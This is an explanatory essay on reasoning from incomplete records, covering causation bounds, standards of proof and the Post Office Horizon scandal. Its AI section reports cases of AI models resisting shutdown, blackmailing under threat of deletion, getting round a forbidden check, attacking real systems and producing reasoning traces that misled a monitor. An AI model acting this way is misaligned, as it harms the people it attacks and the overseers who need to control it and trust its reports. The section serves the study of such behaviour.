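More data of the same kind would make the estimates of the two risks more precise but would not narrow the range between 60% and 100%. Assuming that the exposure never protects anyone would reduce the range to exactly 60%, because all 12 people would then have to be among the 30. Data can refute this assumption, for example by showing a lower risk among exposed people, but can't confirm it, because it concerns what would happen to the same person with and without the exposure.

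Information about Ann can also help. In an example adapted from Dawid and colleagues, half the population has a certain gene. Exposure raises the risk from 12% to 60% in people with the gene and lowers it from 24% to 12% in everyone else. The overall risks are 36% with exposure and 18% without, which put the probability that exposure caused Ann's outcome between 50% and 100%. If Ann has the gene, the range narrows to between 80% and 100%. If she doesn't, it widens to between 0% and 100%. Even if nobody tests her, knowing how the gene changes the risks raises the lower bound from 50% to 67%.

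Evidence about the mechanism can lower the upper bound. Suppose the chemical can cause the illness only by damaging the liver. Liver damage occurs in 25% of exposed people and 2.5% of others, and 90% of people with damage and 10% of people without it fall ill. The overall risks are again 30% and 12%, but the range is now 60% to 76%. A quarter of the exposed people who fall ill have no liver damage, so the exposure can hardly have made the difference for them.

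Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that combining experiments with records of what people do in everyday life can also narrow the range, even if there is confounding. Suppose an experiment shows that 12% of people would fall ill if nobody were exposed, and records show that 12% of the whole population were not exposed and fell ill. These people account for everyone who would fall ill without exposure. None of the exposed people would therefore have fallen ill without it, so the probability of causation in Ann's case is 100%.

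Few real cases are this clear. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who must decide "on the balance of probabilities" when the probability can only be narrowed to between 40% and 80%.

### What an AI agent was trying to do

Suppose a transcript shows that an AI agent deleted code that monitored its actions. The agent may have been confused, perhaps mistaking the code for the cause of a slow program. It may have been seeking a shortcut, because the code blocked a change it needed to make. Or it may have intended to escape monitoring. The same commands, in the same order, could appear in all three cases.

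The explanation matters because it affects what the developer should do. The 2026 article *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* argues for *model forensics*, the investigation of why an AI model acted as it did. In its example, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough if the agent was confused, but an agent that was trying to escape monitoring may look for a way round the filter. The article calls a harmful action a *mistake* if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and *misalignment* if the system knowingly went against the user's intent. Shortcut-seeking can be either, depending on whether the agent knew the user would object.

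The article lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. This looked like an attempt at self-preservation, but it stopped when researchers made clear that the instruction to allow the shutdown took priority over the maths. In another, researchers planted false, defamatory claims about a model's developer in the model's search results, and the model reported invented results. This looked like deception, but further investigation indicated that the model had taken the planted text for an attempt to manipulate it, which it had been trained to ignore. The ten cases show that alarming behaviour can have an innocent explanation, but they don't show how often it does, because they were chosen to make this point.

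The bounds on the probability of causation are also useful here. In one of the ten cases, Hopman and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 would blackmail people when faced with deletion. It did so in 86% of runs when its instructions included a line directing it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals, and in 18% of runs without that line. For a run that had the line and ended in blackmail, the formula gives a probability of between 79% and 95% that the line made the difference. This assumes that there is a fact about how that run would have gone without the line. But showing that the line caused the blackmail doesn't establish the motive. The line may have confused the model about what people wanted or prompted it to protect itself.

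Researchers investigate motives by working out what each explanation predicts and then changing the task to test it. *Model Incrimination*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies this method to six tasks in which models behaved in concerning ways. The researchers first read a model's reasoning to find possible explanations, then tested them with experiments. They had no independent way to find out the true motive, so they looked for several experiments that pointed to the same one.

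In one task, Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to add an automatic check to a software project and then save its work. The project already contained many errors that the new check would catch, so the model could save its work only by fixing them all or by getting round the check, which its instructions didn't allow. It got round the check in 13% of runs. The researchers compared three explanations:

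| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model was avoiding effort | It would take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix | The rate fell as predicted |
| The model thought that it wasn't supposed to fix the errors | When asked about the task in the third person, it would sometimes say not to fix them | It never did |
| The model knew that the developer would disapprove | It would hide the shortcut by choosing a narrow review of its work more often | It didn't |

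The first two results suggest that the model was avoiding effort. The third is harder to interpret. The model may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice of review, or known that the developer would disapprove but had no inclination to hide what it did. Like a missing log entry, the absence of a cover-up is hard to weigh without knowing how often the test would catch one. Researchers could estimate that rate by giving the same test to models trained to hide their actions. The article concludes that the model was lazy and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but adds that this conclusion could easily be wrong.

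Words like "lazy" may also suggest more than the evidence supports. An AI model may have no single, stable motive of the kind that people have, and one part of it may drive an action while another represents the action as wrong. The article therefore treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. A single transcript covers only one situation, so it cannot establish a motive in this sense. Investigators also need to be able to recreate the incident, which requires at least the full message history and a copy of the files. Even these may not be enough if the agent used live services that have since changed.

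### Reasoning traces as evidence of motive

Many AI agents leave a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which is text the model writes as it works out what to do. Because it reads like a running commentary, it may seem the obvious place to look for a motive. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that test scores show what an agent achieved but only logs show how and why. An agent that fixes a bug may have understood it, or it may have copied the answer from the project's history. Another agent may answer honestly only after considering whether to deceive its evaluators. In both cases, the log could reveal a difference that the result would not.

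Kirgis and colleagues' argument is stronger for how something happened than for why. If the log includes every command, it shows whether the agent opened the project's history. A reasoning trace shows what text the model produced, but not whether that text describes what led to the action. They claim that log analysis is necessary for trustworthy evaluation, not that it is sufficient.

Several studies have found that reasoning traces can be *unfaithful*, meaning they leave out or misstate something that affected the model's answer. A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question. Suppose a model chooses B in 20% of runs without the hint and 50% with it. By the earlier formula, the hint made the difference in at least 60% of the runs with the hint that ended in B. If the traces almost never mention the hint, many of them must leave out something important, though nobody can tell which.

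METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that traces can be useful even though people can't take everything in them at face value. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and its experiments suggested that they might. Monitoring doesn't require a trace to explain every decision. For example, a trace that mentions a plan to delete the monitoring code could alert a developer even if it gives a false reason for the plan.

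The reasons a model states in a log can be misleading. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. It said at the time that the models seemed to have believed the targets were simulated, since their reasoning traces regularly described the targets that way. After a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

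The investigation looked most closely at a run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the output of each action without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise signs that the systems were real, but it didn't interpret them that way while pursuing its task.

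Anthropic then reran the model from a point just before it committed to the upload, and edited what it saw. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45%. That share should have fallen if the model had been acting only because it thought the targets were simulated. The model stopped uploading the software by its original route only when it was told explicitly that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

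These results are evidence against a simple mistake, but they don't establish that the model knew it was doing wrong. It may have tended to continue whatever it was already doing. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the scope of the task, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic describes the behaviour as misalignment, in the form of biased reasoning and recklessness, but found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. It remains unclear whether the behaviour was misalignment under the narrower definition in the article on model forensics, which requires the system to know that it is violating the user's intent.

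In another run, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. The transcript correctly recorded that the model had stopped but was a poor guide to what the model would usually do.

The incidents also give mixed support to METR's view of monitoring. New monitors that Anthropic tested on reasoning traces caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5, where the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Even so, Anthropic trusts reasoning traces and follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Its reruns also have weaknesses, because the edited transcripts may be unrealistic and already contain the model's earlier misbehaviour. Anthropic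 was also investigating its own models, although METR has agreed to investigate independently.

Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise to test other models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time the statement was true, so the same trace could come from a model that would never attack a real system or from one that would attack a real system with the same excuse.

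## How strong must the evidence be when a log leaves doubt?

People often have to act before anyone has established what happened. In the silence calculation, Dana and her manager read the same log, but she put the chance that she went out for lunch at 2.4% and he put it at 14.9%, because they assumed different catch rates. The manager can't decide what to do from either figure alone. He also has to consider the consequences he would face if he were wrong.

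### A threshold from the costs of error

Suppose Dana had to stay in that day to watch an open safe. If she went out, someone may have taken money, so the manager is deciding whether to have the contents counted. A *false alarm* is acting on a false claim, which here would waste a morning on counting. A *miss* is failing to act on a true claim, which here could let a theft go unnoticed. Let *F* and *M* be how much worse a false alarm and a miss are than choosing correctly, and let *p* be the probability that Dana went out.

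If the manager orders the count, his expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*, because he is wrong only if she stayed in. If he doesn't, it is *pM*. He should therefore act when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which is the same as:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a wasted count of the safe costs 1 and a missed theft costs 20, the manager should order a count when the probability of theft is above 1/21, or 4.8%. At 2.4%, the expected cost is 0.98 with a count and 0.49 without one, so he should not order it. At 14.9%, the expected costs are 0.85 and 2.98, so he should. His decision therefore depends on how often the log misses an outing.

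The two of them can resolve it without agreeing on an exact catch rate. With these costs, the count is worthwhile only if the log records fewer than 80% of Dana's outings. The earlier test on 100 known outings put the catch rate between 83% and 94%, which would be enough to show that the count isn't worthwhile, whereas the test on ten outings would leave this open because its range went as low as 60%.

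Other decisions based on the same log have different thresholds:

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Act at 2.4%? | Act at 14.9%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the contents of the safe | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | No | Yes |
| Give the job to someone else | 1 | 1 | 50% | No | No |
| Dismiss Dana | 20 | 1 | 95.2% | No | No |

This is why one log can justify an inquiry but not a punishment. An unnecessary inquiry usually does little harm, and it produces new evidence, so the manager can reconsider afterwards. If Dana is unjustly dismissed, she loses her job, and the dismissal produces no evidence about where she was at noon. The formula adds up harms regardless of who suffers them, so a manager who counts only the harm to himself will set the threshold for dismissal too low.

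The formula also needs a probability, which people may not have if there is no reasonable prior, as in Halpern and Pucella's intruder example. The formula can still help them decide whether to quarantine a user. If the likelihood ratio is 100 and wrongly quarantining a user is as bad as missing an intruder, quarantine is right whenever the prior odds of an intruder are higher than 1 to 100. People who can't agree on a prior may still agree on whether the odds are above or below 1 to 100.

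### Legal standards of proof

Courts also vary the standard with the stakes. According to Pardo (2025), in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, US law has three common standards:

- **Preponderance of the evidence**, known elsewhere as the balance of probabilities, is the default in civil cases. In *E.M.D. Sales v. Carrera* (2025), the US Supreme Court said that it lets the two sides share the risk of error roughly equally.
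- **Clear and convincing evidence** is an intermediate standard.
- **Beyond a reasonable doubt** is the highest, and applies to criminal convictions.

*Legal probabilism* is the view that probability theory can explain how courts should weigh evidence and when they should find against a defendant. In a simple version, each standard of proof is a threshold on the probability of guilt or liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) derives these thresholds from how bad each kind of error is. The threshold is 50% if wrongly finding against the defendant is as bad as wrongly finding for him, and 90% if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

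The ratio of false acquittals to false convictions depends on which cases come to court as well as on the threshold, so a 90% threshold does not guarantee nine false acquittals for every false conviction. If every defendant had a 95% probability of guilt, the court would convict them all, with some false convictions but no false acquittals. If every defendant had an 80% probability of guilt, it would acquit them all, and four in five acquittals would be false.

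Courts rarely put numbers on standards of proof, and Pardo calls their sharp boundaries an illusion. In the United States, a judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find the disputed fact proven, and in many cases a reasonable jury could decide either way. If judges could measure precisely whether the evidence met the standard, juries would have little left to decide.

A more basic objection is that a high probability may not be enough, however precisely a court can measure it. Gardiner notes in *Legal Evidence and Knowledge* that in 1902 the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine required a plaintiff to offer evidence "other than a majority of chances". In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, the philosopher Martin Smith describes a Massachusetts case that raised the same issue. In 1941 a bus forced Betty Smith's car into a parked one and drove on. She couldn't identify the bus, but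 only one company, Rapid Transit, ran a line on that street. The bus was therefore probably theirs, but she lost her case and her appeal.

### The gatecrashers

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known example in 1977. The organisers of a rodeo know that 1,000 people attended and 499 paid. They issued no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. They sue one spectator for the price of admission.

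The organisers' records show that 501 of the 1,000 spectators got in without paying, but not whether this spectator was one of them. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%, above the 50% threshold, yet most people think he shouldn't lose. If the organisers could win against him, they could use the same records to win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. A court that aimed only to minimise its errors would let them, because it would make 499 mistakes by ruling against everyone and 501 by ruling for everyone.

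A higher threshold doesn't remove the problem. *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding* (2017) points out that whatever threshold below 100% a court chooses, the probability that a given spectator is a gatecrasher will exceed it if the crowd is large enough and few enough spectators paid. If 999 out of 1,000 spectators didn't pay, for example, each has a 99.9% chance of being a gatecrasher.

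Some probabilists reply that the totals are not evidence against this spectator, because the organisers could present the same totals whether or not he had paid. On this view, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the 50.1% is only a prior. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Dahlman argues that the ratio is well above 1 on plausible assumptions, and Marcello Di Bello argues that it is unknown. Even if the ratio is 1, a probabilist can't simply ignore the prior. The manager's calculation also started from a prior, that Dana goes out on 20% of days.

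Our intuitions may also be wrong. Courts accept eyewitnesses, who are often mistaken, and a well-founded statistic may be more reliable. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) argues that all evidence is ultimately probabilistic. But few people have been willing to let the organisers win, and most writers on the subject try to explain what is wrong with their case.

### Sensitivity

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, start with a lottery. You hold one of a million tickets. The draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. You can be almost certain that you lost, but you don't know it. Now suppose you had one of a thousand tickets and read in the newspaper that another number won. Even if the chance of a misprint makes the probability that you lost exactly the same as before, you now seem to know that you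 lost.

One explanation of why a newspaper's lottery results and the odds differ as evidence that your ticket lost is *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if you most probably wouldn't have held it had it been false. A belief based on the newspaper is sensitive because the paper would probably have printed your number if you had won, whereas the odds would have been the same. Similarly, a court that relied on the rodeo's totals would have ruled against the spectator even if he had paid.

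Whether a log with no entry passes this test depends on its catch rate. If the front-door log records 90% of Dana's outings, it would most probably have contained an entry if she had gone out, so a finding that she stayed in is sensitive. If the log records only 30%, the finding is not sensitive.

Smith objects that a sensitivity test rejects some good verdicts and accepts some bad ones. A court may reasonably believe an unchallenged witness who is lying, but evidence can never be sensitive to a false claim. Sensitive evidence can also be too weak to convict. Suppose 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one of them paid. Joe is caught with a television, and there is no other evidence against him. If Joe stole it on impulse, he would otherwise have left with nothing, and the evidence would have been different. The evidence is sensitive, but it still seems wrong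 to convict him. If Joe is the one who paid, the evidence isn't sensitive, so a court can't apply the test without first deciding whether he is guilty.

Enoch and colleagues suggest that witness testimony is sensitive, at least in the best cases, though Smith thinks this needs more development. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre clarify and defend their account. They have never thought courts should value knowledge for its own sake. They argue that if you had to choose a legal system for your children, you would want the one that convicted fewer innocent people, even if the other based more of its verdicts on knowledge.

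They defend the law's caution by appealing to incentives instead. If a court would rule against every spectator, including those who paid at the gate, the threat of a lawsuit would give nobody a reason to pay. This defence fits the cost threshold well, because a court can count the lost incentive as part of the cost of a finding against the spectator. It explains the lottery less well, because no court is trying to influence anyone's behaviour there.

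### Normic support

Smith proposes that a verdict needs *normic support*. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given the evidence, the claim's being false would require more explanation than its being true. If a witness says that a blue bus hit her and it was actually red, there must be some explanation, such as a hallucination or a grudge. If 90% of the town's buses are blue and the one that hit her was red, nothing needs explaining, because some buses are red. The same is true if the spectator turns out to be one of the 499 who paid.

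Unlike sensitivity, a court can judge this from the evidence in front of it. It also matches how people treat different parts of a log. If a tested badge reader recorded Dana's badge at 09:00 but the badge never passed it, people would look for a fault or a forgery. If Dana was out at noon and the log has no entry, she may have used the side door, as she often does.

The test is harder to apply to a badge reader that randomly misses one badge in fifty. Each miss must have a physical cause, but a lottery draw has physical causes too, so a physical cause alone doesn't show that a miss needs an explanation. This example supports the objection by Enoch and colleagues that it is unclear what it means for something to call for an explanation.

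Requiring normic support may also exclude evidence that courts accept. In a *cold hit*, police find a suspect by searching a database for DNA that matches a sample from the crime scene. Some US appellate courts have ruled that such a match can be enough to convict without other evidence, even though its strength is a statistic about how rare the profile is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith treats cold hits like the gatecrasher evidence, while other philosophers distinguish them. Anyone who agrees with Smith must accept that a court may convict on the word of a fallible witness but not on a DNA match that is much less likely to be wrong.

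### Relative plausibility

Pardo and the evidence scholar Ronald Allen argue that a court compares the two sides' explanations rather than comparing a probability with a threshold. Under this *relative plausibility* theory, the side with the better explanation wins a civil case. In a criminal case, according to their *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility* (2023), there is a reasonable doubt if the prosecution has no plausible explanation or the defendant has one, even if it is less plausible than the prosecution's.

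Pardo therefore thinks the gatecrasher case is not a paradox. It seems like one only if we assume that the strength of the evidence is 50.1% and the standard is 50%, and he rejects both assumptions. He thinks such examples leave out too much to be decided. He also denies that US courts make a general distinction between statistical and other evidence. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that a statistical average was enough to support individual plaintiffs' claims. Enoch and Spectre replied that their theory is about base rates used directly to prove liability, but Pardo doesn't see how that distinguishes the case.

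The organisers have no detailed story about how this spectator got in, but he may have none about paying either, so it is still unclear why they lose. The 2017 article on gatecrashers imagines a stubborn philosopher who insists that "he didn't pay" is a theory of what happened and, given the totals, is slightly more plausible than "he paid". To answer him, Allen and Pardo need to say what makes an explanation good enough to count, without relying on its probability.

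The theory also depends heavily on the parties to offer explanations, because judges and juries may consider others but don't have to. A court that compares only the explanations it hears can make the mistake described earlier, where a log seemed to settle a question only because nobody had thought of a history that gave the other answer.

### Evidential weight

Even when two bodies of evidence make a claim equally probable, one may be more complete. The economist John Maynard Keynes used *weight* to mean the amount of relevant evidence, as distinct from the probability it supports. The evidence for a catch rate of 90% has little weight if it is only Dana's guess, and more if it comes from testing the log on 100 known outings. Dale Nance has argued that courts should require reasonably complete evidence, meaning all the evidence one would expect from a conscientious investigation.

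This explains why the organisers' case looks weak if they haven't checked their cameras or asked anyone what they saw. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we can stipulate that there is nothing more to find and that this is nobody's fault. The organisers then have all the evidence a conscientious investigation would produce, and 50.1% still seems too little, so weight doesn't fully explain the intuition.

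It is more useful for deciding whether to investigate further. Suppose camera footage would show for certain whether Dana left, and retrieving it costs 0.1, on the same scale as the cost of the count. Without the footage, the manager's best choice is to order the count on his own figure, at an expected cost of 0.85, and to do nothing on Dana's figure, at an expected cost of 0.49. Retrieving the footage first lowers the expected cost in both cases, so they should agree to do that even though they disagree about whether to count the money.

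### Can a probability allow for missing evidence?

Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that probabilists and their critics needn't be rivals. He borrows David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs and the method it uses. Sorting numbers, for example, is a task with many possible methods. Similarly, relative plausibility describes the court's task as comparing explanations, and probability theory provides a method for doing this.

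The argument relies on a result by the physicist Richard Cox. If numerical degrees of plausibility meet certain consistency requirements, such as not depending on the order in which the evidence is considered, they can be rescaled to obey the rules of probability. The relative plausibility of two explanations is then their posterior odds. Gelbach (2019), in *It’s all relative*, had already argued that the two approaches are compatible. Wittlin, in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, argues that they also share some problems, including having no objective way to measure the strength of evidence.

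They share a problem in cases with several elements. Suppose a plaintiff must prove two independent claims, each with a probability of 70%. The chance that both are true is only 49%. Lazic replies that the law requires only that each claim meet the standard, and adds that the paradox disappears if we multiply the odds, since (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) ≈ 5.4 in the plaintiff's favour. But multiplying the odds compares the 49% chance that both claims are true with the 9% chance that both are false. It leaves out the 42% chance that exactly one is false, in which case the defendant shouldn't be liable either. Although the plaintiff's account is more probable than any single alternative, the alternatives together have a probability of 51%.

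Lazic also proposes a way to allow for incomplete evidence. His example is a murder case with strong evidence against the accused but no body. He suggests raising the likelihood ratio to a power *k* between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the evidence is complete. Suppose the ratio is 81 and the prior odds are even:

| Power *k* | Adjusted likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 98.8% |
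| ½ | 9 | 90% |
| ¼ | 3 | 75% |

A court with a threshold of 95% would convict only in the first row. The verdict may therefore depend on *k*, and Lazic says only that choosing *k* may be challenging. He regards this as a difficulty in specifying the method, not an objection to probabilism in principle.

The adjustment doesn't help with the gatecrashers. If we start with even odds and treat the totals as evidence, the likelihood ratio is 501/499, or about 1.004. Raising this ratio to any positive power gives a number greater than 1, so the organisers still win on the balance of probabilities. If we treat the totals as the prior instead, the adjustment doesn't affect them.

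For the same reason, the adjustment can weaken a conclusion but never reverse it. This is a serious limitation when records are not missing at random. If someone deleted the entries that would have cleared Dana, the remaining entries may support the wrong conclusion, and no value of *k* can correct that.

*k* is also hard to choose without already knowing what it is supposed to represent. A silent log favours Dana having stayed in by a ratio of 10 if the catch rate is 90%, but only about 1.4 if it is 30%. Setting *k* to 0.15 turns the first ratio into the second, but choosing 0.15 requires knowing that the catch rate is 30%, and anyone who knows that can use the catch rate directly.

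One could instead estimate *k* from many past cases that had the same kind of gap and in which the truth later came out, by choosing the power at which claims rated 90% probable turned out to be true 90% of the time. In few murder cases without a body does the truth later become certain, and those few may be unusual. This is easier with logs, because an engineer can delete entries from complete logs and check how often the remaining ones lead to the wrong answer. But the engineer has to delete entries in the same way that the real ones were lost, which again requires an observation model.

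## Who bears the doubt when records are missing or disputed?

### Burdens and presumptions

When the evidence falls short of the standard of proof, the side with the burden of proof loses. Suppose a disciplinary panel must decide whether Dana left the safe unattended, and both sides accept the manager's figure of 14.9% for the chance that she went out. On the balance of probabilities, Dana wins whoever has the burden, because the chance that she stayed in is 85.1%. If the standard is 95%, neither side can meet it, so whoever has the burden loses. Under either standard, the panel can decide the case without finding out where she was.

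Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The *burden of persuasion* is the one just described, and the *burden of production* is the duty to offer enough evidence for the court to consider an issue. The two can fall on different parties. In an English criminal trial, a defendant who relies on self-defence must point to some evidence of it, but the prosecution then has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

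Under a *rebuttable presumption*, a court treats a claim as true until someone produces evidence against it. For example, many legal systems presume that a person has died if nobody has heard from them for seven years. To make a finding of death, by contrast, a court weighs evidence about what happened to that person. If the person comes home, the presumption lapses, whereas a finding would turn out to have been wrong.

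Some presumptions shift only the burden of production. Once the other side offers enough evidence to dispute the presumed fact, the presumption no longer applies, and the party that originally had to persuade the court must still do so. This is the normal rule in US federal civil cases. Other presumptions also shift the burden of persuasion, so the other side has to prove that the presumed fact is false.

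### What Horizon recorded

Around 2000, the British Post Office introduced a computer system called Horizon, operated by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, used it to serve customers and keep accounts. The High Court judge Fraser (2019) explains in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* that the cash and stock in a branch were supposed to match Horizon's figures at the start of each trading period of four or five weeks. Horizon then recorded every transaction and delivery, and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have at the end. If the subpostmaster counted less than that, the branch had a shortfall.

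So Horizon never recorded anyone taking money. People inferred that money was missing from the difference between a calculated figure and a counted one. Suppose a branch starts with £5,000 in cash and ends with a shortfall of £140. Each of these histories would produce it:

| What happened | Horizon's figure | Cash in the branch | Is money missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant stole £140 | £5,000 | £4,860 | Yes |
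| The subpostmaster gave a customer £140 too much | £5,000 | £4,860 | Yes, by mistake |
| A customer withdrew £140, but Horizon didn't record it | £5,000 | £4,860 | No |
| Someone outside the branch added a false £140 deposit to its data | £5,140 | £5,000 | No |

Something close to the third history happened in March 2015. A subpostmaster reported paying out cash, but the session had not finished properly and a recovery program had failed. Fujitsu, which put the withdrawal at £140 after a correction, noted that the branch would be short until the Post Office adjusted its accounts. The Post Office replied that automatic reporting had caught the problem.

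The Post Office attributed unexplained shortfalls to carelessness, fault or crime by subpostmasters. It demanded the money from them and prosecuted many itself. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing nearly £75,000, although the judge had told them there was no direct evidence that she had taken any money. When Lee Castleton contested a shortfall in a civil case, the judge held that he had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He lost and went bankrupt.

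### The presumption that a computer was working

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 originally put the burden on prosecutors. They could use a statement in a computer's records only if they showed that the computer had been working properly and that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the statement inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that the section served "no useful purpose". According to Mason's *Evidence from computers*, it recommended that courts instead presume that "mechanical instruments", including computers, were in order unless there was evidence to the contrary.

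The Post Office argued for repealing section 69, according to the Solicitors Journal. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and the repeal took effect in the year that prosecutions based on Horizon began. The barrister Paul Marshall, who later represented subpostmasters, argues that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that operators can see most computer errors and that operators' own input causes most of them.

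In principle, a defendant can easily rebut the presumption. According to the Expert Witness Institute (EWI), someone who shows that the software may not have been functioning correctly shifts the burden to the party relying on it, who must then prove that it was. The prosecution must still prove guilt. But Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal* calls the challenge usually insurmountable, because subpostmasters could not observe the faults and had no way to find evidence of them. They could point to the shortfall, but the Post Office was already using that as evidence against them.

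It is hard to know how much the presumption itself contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. Judges and juries may simply have believed that computers work. In Castleton's case, the burden came from his signature on the accounts. Abolishing the presumption would not by itself change that belief or the burden created by signing accounts.

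### What the High Court found in 2019

Alan Bates and hundreds of other subpostmasters sued the Post Office together. In one trial, about Horizon itself, Fraser had to answer 15 agreed questions. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), who represented the subpostmasters, report in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that the court found numerous problems with Horizon and ruled in their clients' favour. It concluded that software errors could cause apparent shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. It also found that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust".

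The court found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete data in a branch's accounts remotely, without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. A technician repairing one error could accidentally introduce another. A subpostmaster who knew that nobody in the branch had made a mistake would still be unable to explain the shortfall.

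Fraser's technical appendix goes through more than twenty groups of alleged errors, many of which did not change any branch's accounts. In December 2005, for instance, some branches' screens froze when staff tried to accept a correction from the Post Office, because its text contained a string of 35 characters without a space, which the program couldn't split across lines. Fifty other branches reported the freeze that month. The subpostmaster at one branch could see that her screen had frozen, but only people with access to reports from the whole network could see that other branches had the same problem.

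Errors in the figures could be harder to notice. In January 2004, a software fix introduced a fault that doubled the value of cheques when one subpostmaster declared them. Fujitsu proposed a workaround within two days, and Fraser found that the fault had no lasting effect on the accounts.

In September 2010, another subpostmaster reported losing £80. Fujitsu's support staff could find no user error. The branch could see corrections only from the previous 40 days, so any investigation of July's transactions needed archived data, and there is no evidence that anyone requested it. The subpostmaster didn't supply the details Fujitsu asked for, and Fujitsu closed the report as "no fault in product". Fraser called this misleading and treated the report as evidence of a bug. Fujitsu lacked the evidence to establish that the product was sound, but still recorded that it had no fault.

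The judgment established that software errors and remote changes could have caused the shortfalls, which made the shortfalls much weaker evidence of theft. It didn't decide what caused each claimant's shortfall. In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned dozens of convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed an act to quash most of those that remained. Ministers acknowledged that this might clear some people who had stolen money. Like a burden of proof, the act resolved the cases without establishing what had happened in each branch.

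### An untested observation model

The reported shortfall is Horizon's figure minus the cash counted. It can be split into two parts:

reported shortfall = (Horizon's figure − cash that should be there) + (cash that should be there − cash counted)

If the subpostmaster counted correctly, the shortfall is the error in the records plus the money actually missing. The accounts give only the total. A court that presumes Horizon was working sets the error to zero and treats the whole shortfall as missing money. This presumption is an observation model in which the system records every transaction and never records a false one. The earlier badge-log examples sometimes used a similar model, but they stated it as an assumption, and an engineer could test the badge reader.

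The parties' list of questions contained another assumption. They asked how far Horizon was "robust" and "extremely unlikely to be the cause of shortfalls in branches", which are different claims. Suppose that in one month, 10,000 branches produce 40 shortfalls, of which 10 come from theft, 20 from mistakes at the counter and 10 from software errors. Horizon's accounts are correct for 99.9% of branches, which sounds robust, but software caused a quarter of the shortfalls, as many as theft did. Prosecutors look only at branches with shortfalls, so they can infer little about the cause from the system's overall reliability until they know how common theft and mistakes are.

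The Post Office and Fujitsu could have tested the model by putting known transactions through Horizon and checking the resulting accounts, or by comparing its records with those of banks and other clients. They could also have searched Fujitsu's fault reports for other branches with the same symptoms. A subpostmaster could do little more than recount the cash and look through whatever reports the branch terminal provided. The Post Office could request audit data from Fujitsu, but the parties disputed whether Fujitsu's charges discouraged it from doing so.

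### Attempts to change the presumption

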